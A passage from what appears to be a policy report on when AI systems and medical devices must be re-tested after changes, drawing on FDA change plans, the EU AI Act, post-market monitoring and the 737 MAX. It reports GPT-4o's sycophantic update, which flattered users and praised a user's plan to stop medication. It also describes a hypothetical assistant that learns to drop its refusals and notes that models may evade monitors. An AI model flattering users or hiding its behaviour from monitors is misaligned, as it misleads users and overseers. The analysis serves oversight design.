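A predetermined change plan is a description, approved in advance, of changes a maker may make without a new approval. Congress gave the FDA power to accept such plans for medical devices in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, explains how they should work for AI:

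1. The company writes the plan. It lists a few specific changes and says how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each one. It fixes the pass marks in advance and weighs the benefits and risks.
2. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If the agency accepts it, the plan becomes part of the authorisation.
3. When the company wants to make a change, it checks that the plan lists that change, and then follows the agreed protocol.
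4. If the new version passes, the company releases it, tells users and files the evidence in its own records. It does not need to apply again.
5. If the plan does not list the change, or the new version fails, the ordinary rules apply and the company will probably need a new authorisation. Releasing a significant change anyway would generally be illegal.

A plan cannot change what the device is for, and altering the plan itself generally requires a new application.

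Imvaria's Fibresolve program is a good example because both the plan and its use are on public record. It analyses chest scans and suggests whether a patient has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. On 7 November 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a plan that allows a new model architecture, new training data and extra inputs alongside the scan. Each new version must perform no worse than the one before, by the same statistical standards as in the original authorisation.

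*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Imvaria's chief executive, compares the program before and after the company added a second neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the program flagged, rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Specificity, the share of other patients it correctly did not flag, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. In each group, the new version classified three more patients correctly.

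The plan allowed sensitivity to be up to 10 percentage points lower in version 2. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so version 2 passed comfortably, although the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

A rule that only compares each version with the last one can miss a gradual decline. With a 10-point margin and a test of this size, an update that lost three points of sensitivity would probably pass, and five such updates in a row would take sensitivity from 41% to 26%. Fibresolve's plan guards against this by also requiring each version to meet the original thresholds for sensitivity and specificity, which is a cruder version of aviation's rule about earlier changes.

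The larger weakness is that the re-test of version 2 used the same 300 patients Imvaria had used to get version 1 authorised, with scans dating from 2005 to 2018. In its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA had warned that the results might not hold for modern equipment, disagreed with how the study set its targets, and required a further study on modern scans after release. The re-test is decent evidence that the update did not worsen results for those patients, but little evidence of how version 2 performs on scans from newer machines. A change plan can therefore repeat the first test's defects in the re-test of every later version.

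### The AI Act's exemption for planned changes

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

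The description of planned changes under the EU AI Act looks like the FDA's change plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. The FDA expects specific changes, each with a test and a pass mark. Under the Act, a provider might try submitting just a sentence saying that it will update the model from time to time to improve performance.

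A provider that assesses itself would write the plan, accept it and later decide whether a change fits it, so there may be no one in a position to object. An authority could challenge that decision afterwards, but only if it found out about it. The exemption is reasonable where a notified body reads the plan first, but without that check it could exempt almost any change.

The definition has two further problems. A provider would often need a re-test to find out whether a change "affects" compliance, so it has to guess the result to decide whether a re-test is required. The Act also has no equivalent of the aviation rule that counts earlier changes, so a provider could make a large change in small steps.

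The rule on substantial modification deals better with changes in a system's purpose. It applies when a company starts selling an unchanged system for a new use, which a rule covering only changes to the product would miss.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. The next update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right.

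OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got through. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

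Before releasing the new version, OpenAI ran automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, while the problem with this version was flattery. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of real users, who seemed to like it. But people tend to like flattery, so a test of whether users were pleased was likely to favour a version that flattered them.

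Some staff who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy. It released the model because the test results were good, despite a few people's unease.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Users soon found that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans (VentureBeat, 2025). When one user wrote about stopping their medication and going on a spiritual journey, the model replied, "I am so proud of you".

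By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model's behaviour went against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. The Spec has a section on avoiding sycophancy, but the release process had no test for it.

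### Which rule would have caught it

The drug tiers might not have caught the problem with OpenAI's change. A company that expected a subtle change could have filed it as moderate, waited 30 days and gone ahead. A stricter reading would make it major, since a new reward signal is a bit like a new step in a chemical synthesis. A reviewer would then have seen OpenAI's data before release, but those data showed good test scores and satisfied users. The drug rule requires the company to describe the studies it performed, so the reviewer would have had to notice that a study was missing.

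A change plan might well have let the update through. It would have set the tests in advance, and if they were the tests OpenAI was already using, the new version would have passed. The best chance of stopping it would have been for the FDA to refuse to include the change in a plan, because "a better personality" is neither specific nor easy to verify.

Aviation's approach had the best chance of catching the fault. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a change meets every applicable requirement in the areas it affects. If the Model Spec had been the standard, OpenAI would have needed evidence on sycophancy and would have found that it had none. Judging the changes together, as aviation does, would also have helped, because the fault seems to have come from their combination. This assumes that the standard mentions sycophancy and that somebody accepts that a change to a chatbot's personality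 could affect it.

A rule about when a company must re-test is not much use if the test measures the wrong thing. After releasing a sycophantic model update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a launch, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", which is awkward for any tiered system, because the tiers depend on recognising small changes beforehand.

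### Six changes under three rules

Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions. Evaluators tested it without internet access, and a regulator approved it. The approval includes a change plan that permits fine-tuning on newer customer conversations, as long as the new version does no worse on a fixed set of tests. The table sorts six possible changes. The drug and aviation columns are analogies, and a specialist could dispute several of the entries.

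| Change | Drug tiers | Changed product rule | Change plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch to the surrounding software | Minor, or moderate with immediate release | Minor | Not in the plan, but too small to need a new approval |
| New system prompt with a warmer tone | Moderate: notify and wait 30 days | Major, probably not significant | Not in the plan; new approval if it could significantly affect safety |
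| Fine-tuning on newer conversations | Major: wait for approval | Major; significant if it and earlier changes add up | Go ahead if the tests pass |
| Web access | Major: wait for approval | Significant, because an assumption behind the tests has failed | Not in the plan; new approval |
| Releasing the weights for anyone to download | Unclear: same product, but the company gives up its quality controls | Unclear: the assumptions fail, but the design has not changed | Unsuitable for a plan, because the company cannot control later versions |
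| Advising customers on their medicines | Major, as a change of labelling | Significant if the maker alters the design for it; otherwise perhaps no trigger | Unsuitable for a plan, because the intended use changes; new approval |

The rules lead to the same result for the patch and roughly the same result for web access. Only the aviation rule would also require the parts of the chatbot affected by web access to meet today's standards. That could be valuable, since a chatbot approved two years ago may not have had to meet any requirement about malicious instructions hidden in web pages.

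The drug tiers and the change plan differ most on fine-tuning. The tiers would block release of a fine-tuned model until a regulator agreed, while the plan would let the company release it the same day. This difference is smaller in practice because, under the plan, the regulator has already reviewed the method. The eCFR text contains an early version of the same idea. A drug maker can ask the FDA to approve a testing protocol for a type of change, and the agency may then allow a lower tier for that type. The plan's safety depends on its fixed set of tests, and GPT-4o is a reason to be careful about relying on them.

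The system prompt is hard to assign to a tier because the choice depends on what effects people think tone can have. Before April 2025, many people would have called a warmer tone a minor change.

None of the rules works well for the release of weights. Drug makers, aircraft manufacturers and device companies keep some control over their products and can recall them. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot get them back, and anyone with the skill can train the safeguards away. Because the release does not change the model, an AI law that relied on a general definition of modification could easily fail to cover it. The law would do better to list the release of weights explicitly as a trigger for re-testing.

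### Urgent fixes

Requiring re-testing delays repairs as well as harmful changes. If a new assessment is slow or expensive, a company may leave a known fault in place or stop improving the product. Something similar already seems to happen with medical AI in Europe. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the paperwork and cost of re-assessment often lead makers to sell a model that never changes, even though such a model loses accuracy as patients, clinical practice and equipment change. The EU's proposed reform would introduce change plans for devices, which would help with changes a maker can predict, but makers of the more innovative products often cannot predict theirs.

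OpenAI's first remedy for GPT-4o's sycophancy was a new system prompt, introduced late on a Sunday night. A law that required a test before every configuration change would have kept the sycophantic version running until the test was finished.

The second remedy, going back to the previous version, avoids this problem because that version had already been through OpenAI's release process and months of use. Any re-testing rule should let a company return to an approved version at once, unless the old version has a security flaw that the new one fixed.

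The drug rule handles other urgent repairs sensibly. The FDA can name categories of change that a company may release as soon as the agency receives the supplement. These include extra quality checks and stronger label warnings, which mostly make a drug safer. The FDA reviews the changes afterwards, and if it rejects a manufacturing change, it can order the company to stop distributing the drug. For a major change, the company can ask for a faster review on public health grounds.

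A little arithmetic shows when it makes sense to release first and test later. Suppose that a known fault does harm worth a per day. A patch would remove it, but with probability q the patch brings a new fault, which does harm worth b per day until a re-test finds it after D days. Waiting for the test costs aD. Releasing at once costs qbD on average. Releasing first is therefore better when

a > qb.

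The length of the test cancels out. If one patch in ten causes a new fault, the company should release first unless the new fault would be more than ten times as bad as the old one. For a feature that repairs nothing, a is close to zero, so the company should test first. The formula assumes that the company can withdraw the patch if the test finds a fault, so it does not support releasing model weights first and testing them later.

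Companies would be tempted to describe ordinary updates as urgent repairs. To prevent this, the law could make the interim permission a conditional approval that lapses after a short period, perhaps 30 days, unless the company has submitted the re-test results. It could also limit the permission to changes that only add a safeguard or remove an ability. A patch that also gives the model a new tool would then have to wait for the re-test.

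### Systems that learn during use

Every rule so far depends on a distinct moment of change, such as a new version, prompt or customer, which a system that learns continually doesn't have. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes CodeBot, an imaginary programming assistant whose weights shift a little whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, CodeBot is a different model from the one evaluators tested, even though nobody decided to update it.

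The essay describes one way a test result could become outdated without anyone attacking the system. CodeBot refuses a request, and the user objects that they are a security professional, which is often true. If the system learns from whether users end up satisfied, then over thousands of conversations it learns to comply when they object. Its refusals weaken, and the original test result is no longer accurate.

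In January 2026 the essay's author thought that frontier models were still a long way from learning like this at scale. Regulators have little experience of it in smaller systems either. *AEGIS* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with machine learning by June 2026, and that makers generally lock the model once the device is on the market. The FDA is willing to consider change plans for automatic updates, and suggests that companies limit how far the updates may go. Article 43(4) of the AI Act was written with learning systems in mind, but the Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply.

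The essay's most practical proposal is a drift bound. Because the technology has no clear moment of change, the regulator would define one. The law would require the system to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and exceeding that distance would trigger a new evaluation.

A lower limit detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose an evaluator sends the system 1,000 harmful requests every week, and it complied with 1% of them, or about ten, when first tested. Even if nothing changed, the count would vary by chance, and an alarm set at 16 would go off in about one week in twenty. Roughly nine years out of ten would then have at least one false alarm. Raising the limit to 22 would reduce false alarms to about one every 25 years. But if the true rate doubled to 2%, the alarm would go off in about five weeks out of six with the lower limit,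 and only about one week in three with the higher one. A regulator might reasonably accept the higher limit and a delay of a few weeks if the failures were not catastrophic.

The weekly test can also make its own later results less reliable, because a system that learns from its conversations could learn from the test and become good at passing it. The evaluator can avoid most of this by testing a frozen copy and then discarding it. A log of what the system learned, which the essay also recommends, would help explain an alarm after it went off.

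The line between fixed and learning systems is not sharp, because many chatbots keep notes on their users from one conversation to the next. The essay distinguishes this from continual learning because the weights do not change and a company can delete a bad note. But OpenAI found that in some cases a user's stored memory made the sycophancy worse. A chatbot with fixed weights can therefore behave differently after months with the same person, and an evaluator who starts every test with an empty memory will miss the difference.

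## Monitoring and studies after release

People will discover CodeBot's drift, or a change in a chatbot's behaviour after months with the same person, only if they keep looking after release. Post-market monitoring is the systematic collection of evidence about a product once people are using it. The term covers duties that differ considerably in what they can reveal.

The weakest duty is to report problems, which is passive because the authority waits for a manufacturer, doctor or user to notice them. In active surveillance, someone searches for problems, for example by comparing a product's error rates across hospitals every month. A manufacturer may also have to run a study because the authority gave it permission on incomplete evidence in return for a promise to answer a particular question later.

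| Duty | What it can find that a pre-release test cannot | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting problems | Rare and striking harms; uses nobody foresaw | Harms that look ordinary; how common a harm is |
| Active surveillance | Drift, as users, data or equipment change | Whether people would be better off without the product |
| A study the maker owes | Whether the product does any good; harms hidden among similar events with other causes | Anything outside the study's question |

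Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 3,000 conversations has about a 3% chance of catching it, whereas a million real conversations will contain about ten cases. But if users report only one case in twenty, the authority receives one report for every two million conversations. If the chatbot then starts giving dangerous advice twice as often, the authority receives two reports, and it can't distinguish that increase from chance.

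### How much reporting misses

American device makers must report certain problems to the FDA's MAUDE database, and health professionals may do so voluntarily. European regulators publish manufacturers' notices about corrective action. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched both sources for 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They found no matching entry for 826 of them. The search relied on product and company names, so it may have missed some entries. Even so, the reports did poorly, because 22 of the 43 devices with problems serious enough for a recall had no matching entry.

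Thirty-one devices had reports about how people used them, and 12 of those devices had a recall. Pre-release tests are bad at showing how people will use a device, because testers mostly use it as its maker intended and hospital staff may not.

Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* proposes two kinds of active surveillance for medical AI whose outputs vary unpredictably. The first reruns the original test set at intervals, which lengthen if the device proves stable. In the second, hospitals that use the same device would pool summary figures on errors and malfunctions to make outliers and trends easier to spot.

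The pooled figures seem more valuable. Paragon cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis. A 2021 study found it substantially less accurate than its developer had reported. Rerunning the developer's own test would probably not have revealed this, because it would have used the same patients as before. Paragon also notes that the FDA has only limited power to order surveillance of marketed devices, and too few staff to do much more of it.

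### Accelerated approval and the Makena case

The FDA's accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, is the best-documented system for requiring studies after release. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition based on its effect on a substitute measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that the agency considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one, and if not, the agency may withdraw it. Unlike the EU's conditional marketing authorisation, the American approval has no end date, so an overdue trial does not by itself take the drug off the market.

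Makena, for example, was an injection of a synthetic hormone for women who were carrying one baby and had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it on 3 February 2011, according to JD Supra, which cites the approval letter. The evidence was a small study suggesting that the drug reduced premature births, according to Fortune (2023).

The confirmatory trial did not verify clinical benefit. In 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval, and the company asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. According to the agency's report, the drug centre, the manufacturer Covis and members of the public gave presentations, and an advisory committee then voted. Both sides had until 6 March 2023 to submit further arguments. On 6 April the agency's commissioner and chief scientist announced the withdrawal, which also covered eight generic applications.

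Makena had been on the market for just over twelve years, including more than two after the FDA's own experts proposed withdrawing it. It could cause blood clots, depression and allergic reactions. Fortune reports that this was the first time the FDA formally forced such a drug off the market, because in every earlier case the company gave in once the agency's intentions were clear. Makena's approval ended by revocation, which a company could make very slow by fighting it.

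The case also shows why reporting could not have replaced the trial. Many women who have had one premature birth later carry a baby to term without any drug, and others give birth early again. A doctor watching a single patient therefore couldn't tell whether Makena had worked, and had nothing to report. Only a comparison with similar women who did not take the drug could show whether it worked.

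Congress changed the rules in December 2022, between the hearing and the decision. According to AgencyIQ's *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*, the FDA can now require, "as appropriate", that a confirmatory study be under way before approval or within a set time afterwards. RAPS reports that the agency must also set the study's conditions by the date of approval, and that these may include enrolment targets and other milestones. The law also streamlined the procedure for withdrawing a drug whose maker doesn't keep its commitments, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

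### What became of the cancer drugs

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed up on the trials that companies were required to run. It used public FDA data on 129 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2023, counting a drug separately for each use. More than five years had passed since 46 of these approvals, which were granted between 2013 and 2017.

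Of those 46 approvals, the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval. Ten (22%) had been withdrawn, and seven (15%) were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 (43%), so the FDA must have converted at least nine without such evidence.

Of the 48 conversions to regular approval in the full sample, 19 rested on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival (how long patients live without their cancer getting worse) and seven on tumour shrinkage, in most cases together with how long it lasted. One went ahead despite a negative trial. More than half of the conversions therefore replaced one indirect measure with another. In 30 of the 48 cases, the regular approval was also for a different use from the original, such as an earlier stage of treatment, which can leave it unclear whether the drug helps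 patients in its original use.

Converting an accelerated approval to a regular one ends the maker's obligation to supply more evidence, and this can happen before the evidence arrives. Cliff told the American Association for Cancer Research that the FDA gives up significant leverage at that point, because getting further trials finished or a drug withdrawn becomes harder (AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024)).

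The study drew fierce criticism, including a BioCentury commentary titled *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice*. Failing to show a benefit does not prove there is none. Cliff himself acknowledges that patients with slower cancers often go on to other treatments, which can blur any difference in survival. The data also showed some improvement, with the time to withdrawal falling from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period.

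Early access also helps people. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* estimates that about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, used cancer drugs under accelerated approval up to the end of 2020. About 80% took them for uses that the FDA later converted to regular approval. About 30,000, or 17%, took them for uses that were later withdrawn, and in 2020 alone that share was about a quarter.

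### Recalls of medical AI

Most medical AI reaches the American market by an easier route than new drugs do. Under the 510(k) procedure, a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and does not have to test the device on patients first. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They also recorded whether the FDA's summaries mentioned clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a prospective trial.

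Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of which concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. After adjusting for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, the researchers found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

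This association does not prove that validation prevents recalls. Companies that validate their products may be more careful in other ways. Recalls also depend on someone finding the fault, so a little-used device may have no recalls simply because few people have tried it. Wider use could partly explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls.

Ren and colleagues give a reason to be more cautious about the size of the effect. In their data, 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study had a recall, compared with 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those with missing information. The gap shrank after they adjusted for other differences, including whether the product was standalone software or came with hardware. Missing information was then associated with a 39% higher hazard of recall, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to about three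 and a half times as high.

Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring forward-looking tests before clearance or issuing clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. The second option would spare the regulator a dispute like the one over Makena.

### Article 72 of the AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. On paper this is active surveillance, but the article does not require a specific study or set a date by which the provider must reach an answer.

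The main weakness is access to data. Under the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the relevant data "may be provided by deployers", the organisations that use the system. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant, but they have no duty to supply regular figures. Article 72 also excludes sensitive operational data held by police forces, so monitoring may be weakest for some of the uses that affect people most.

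Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 made monitoring plans less uniform. Under the original Article 72, which the EU AI Act's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance* shows beside the new wording, the Commission had to adopt a binding template and a list of required elements by 2 February 2026. The European Parliament and Council replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for the listed uses begin. They wanted to let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisations. That is reasonable for a small company with one product, but authorities will find it harder to compare plans or show that one is inadequate.

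Digital Policy Alert lists the monitoring duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. This matches the text of the amended Act, which postponed parts of Chapter III but not Article 72, which is in Chapter IX. However, the postponed parts contain both the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check, so providers have little to monitor against until those parts apply.

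Older systems may be exempt from monitoring. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and never redesigns it would have no monitoring duty under Article 72, even for copies it sells years later. Systems intended for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030. The exemption is odd because the systems that people have used longest can provide the most evidence.

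### Cloud services for the US government

A buyer can demand continuing evidence even if it has no general power to regulate. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets security requirements for cloud services that American federal agencies use. An independent assessor tests the service, and an agency then decides whether to authorise its use.

To keep its authorisation under the programme's traditional form, the supplier must scan its systems for known weaknesses every month, keep a list of those it has not yet fixed, with a deadline for each, and have an assessor retest part of its defences every year. It must also tell the government about significant changes. If the supplier stops providing evidence or its unfixed weaknesses accumulate, an agency can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. This is revocation, because the agency still has to decide to act, though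 a customer can stop buying a product more easily than a regulator can ban one.

Governments could write similar terms into AI contracts, and a supplier that wanted the business would have a reason to accept them. Deciding what to count would be difficult. An unpatched security hole is fairly definite because it has a known fix and a date by which the supplier should apply it. FedRAMP's checks also concern the security of the service, and a secure chatbot can still give dangerous advice.

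### Monitoring AI models in use

General-purpose AI has no agreed outcome to measure, whereas cancer researchers agree that living longer is better even though they argue about substitute measures. OpenAI had plenty of evidence from real users before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but that evidence was misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA's approach transfers best to particular applications, where an evaluator can check whether a product works, and poorly to the general models they are built on.

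Patient outcomes are the better measure of a medical AI device, but most such devices on the American market have no linked prospective study of them, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Regulators could at least require such studies for diagnostic software. But the most feared risks of frontier models can't be studied this way, because nobody can run a trial to find out whether a model helps terrorists make a pathogen. RAPS reports that the FDA would not consider accelerated approval for a drug if an adequate confirmatory trial was not feasible. By that standard, a promise of later proof should not count in favour of releasing a model that poses such a risk.

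The records are also mostly private. A company that runs its own model can search the conversations, as Anthropic did when it scanned its transcripts for break-ins, but outsiders can't repeat the search. Some business customers also choose services that keep no logs. There are good reasons not to give a regulator everyone's chats, but a law could have an independent auditor run agreed searches on the company's premises and publish only the totals.

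Logs also cover only what happens inside the product. The developer may see that a model recommended rejecting a loan application, while the bank knows whether similar applicants repaid. AI Now points out that the people who buy an AI system are often different from those it is used on, and a rejected applicant may not know there was a system to complain about. Monitoring outcomes therefore requires contracts or laws that make deployers send results back, perhaps as summary figures like those Paragon proposes for hospitals.

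None of this helps once a company has published a model's weights, because people can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see the conversations or count the users. Researchers can still test modified versions that appear online and investigate reported harms, but they can't calculate a failure rate. A permission that depends on monitoring makes little sense for such a release, so the evidence has to be good enough before the weights are published.

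Even with complete logs, a monitoring system can miss bad behaviour, and AISI has found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A regulator should therefore ask for tests of the monitoring system as well as its results. An evaluator could secretly add known examples of bad behaviour to the logs and see how many the system flags. If it flags 80% of the planted examples and eight real ones, there are probably around ten real cases in total. This estimate holds only if the real cases are as easy to spot as the planted ones, which is doubtful when a model can hide what it is doing.

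### Whether promised evidence lowers the bar

Critics of owed studies say they make it easier to release a product that isn't ready. The authority can reassure itself that the study will settle the open questions, and once the product is on sale, the company earns money from it for as long as the study is unfinished. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Accelerated approval*, writes that the major criticism of the American system is that companies finish trials late or not at all. The trial may also become harder to run, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to risk being put in a comparison group.

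A simple model shows how much the delay matters. Let q be the chance that a product turns out not to work. It brings a benefit worth b per year if it works and does harm worth h per year if it doesn't. The study takes D years whether or not the product is on sale, and withdrawal takes another W years after a bad result. Releasing now is better than waiting for the study when

(1 − q)b > qh(1 + W/D).

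If withdrawal is immediate, W is zero and only the odds and the stakes matter. If a three-year study leads to a three-year dispute, the right-hand side doubles, so the product has to look twice as promising to justify early release. An authority that cannot withdraw products quickly should therefore demand more evidence before release. If approval lapses when a study fails or is missing, W is close to zero.

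The usual reply to the objection is to require that the study be under way before approval. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA had converted from accelerated to full approval. Conversion took a median of 2.78 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at accelerated approval, and 5.59 years when it was not. The gap was about the same when they included approvals that ended in withdrawal.

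Part of that gap arises because trials that begin earlier normally finish earlier. Companies may also start trials sooner for drugs they believe in, and the study found that drugs with greater benefits reached full approval faster. The study left out 34 approvals that were still unresolved. But the rule is meant to make trials start earlier, because that shortens the time during which patients take a drug on provisional evidence.

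The FDA seems to take the rule seriously. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports that Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer centre, said he would refuse accelerated approval unless a confirmatory trial was under way, even for a drug that looked safe and effective. Ropes & Gray (2025) notes that the agency generally intends to enforce the requirement. The FDA's guidance on what counts as under way, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), was still a draft in May 2026.

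Starting a study early does not ensure that it addresses the right question, as the cancer conversions show. Timing is a further problem for AI. Drug makers can spend three years studying a molecule that stays the same, but an AI company may replace its model several times in that period, so a study of one version would end after people had stopped using it.

Regulators could reduce the risk that a study lacks a control group or is never finished by building it into the product's release. An AI system that detects strokes could go first to a randomly chosen half of the participating hospitals, which would be compared with the other half from the first day. The maker would log which version each hospital used and report results every few months, and permission to expand to the other hospitals would depend on those results. The study would then have a control group before the product was in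 use everywhere, and the maker would have a commercial reason to finish it.

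## Reviews triggered by incidents

An incident-triggered review gives somebody a duty to reopen an approval when monitoring turns up bad news. It has four parts:

1. a reportable event, defined clearly enough that a company knows when one has happened
2. a deadline for telling the authority
3. a body that goes back to the evidence behind the approval and checks whether it still holds
4. a power to restrict the product in the meantime.

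Many reporting laws contain only the first two. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose AI. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that some American states have since set deadlines, including 15 days in California and, starting in 2027, 72 hours in New York and Illinois. But developers in those states do not need approval to release a model, so there is no approval to reopen after an incident is reported.

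A company that reports an incident will usually explain what happened and what it has fixed. It may not explain which assumption in the original tests turned out to be false, which is easy to leave out because the report can seem complete without it. Other approvals may depend on the same assumption.

### How aviation responds to accidents

American aviation divides the work between two agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot make rules or ground aircraft, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can do both. The separation is useful because the FAA's own approval may have contributed to a crash, and the FAA is badly placed to find that out. The NTSB sends its recommendations to the FAA, which must reply within 90 days but may refuse them. When an American-designed aircraft crashes abroad, the country where it crashed normally leads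 the investigation and the NTSB takes part.

The FAA's main tool is the airworthiness directive, a binding order about a product it has already approved. It issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design. The directive may require inspections, repairs or new limits on how crews fly, and nobody may operate an aircraft that does not comply. The type certificate remains in force, but it no longer permits everything it did before. In an emergency the FAA can skip public consultation and issue a directive within days.

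The system has a strong safety record. The FAA's testimony *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) reports one passenger death on US commercial airlines in the previous ten years, over more than 90 million flights. That count excludes the two crashes that prompted the testimony, which happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia and involved an aircraft the FAA had approved.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA granted the first 737 MAX an amended type certificate on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The plane was the twelfth derivative of the 737, so Boeing was amending an existing approval instead of seeking a new one.

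The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed signals of both a steep angle to the airflow and a high g-force, and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time.

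During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition, so one faulty sensor could now trigger the system, and do so repeatedly. Key FAA staff did not learn the extent of the change. The agency had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual when it understood that the system would almost never operate. Boeing's safety assessment also assumed that pilots would recognise a misfire and counter it within seconds. The FAA's judgement therefore rested partly on an earlier version of MCAS and partly on an assumption about how pilots would react.

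On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board (JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020)).

The FAA quickly issued an emergency airworthiness directive, on 7 November, FlightGlobal reports. The directive gave crews instructions for recognising and stopping unwanted nose-down movement but did not mention MCAS by name. Boeing began to rewrite the software.

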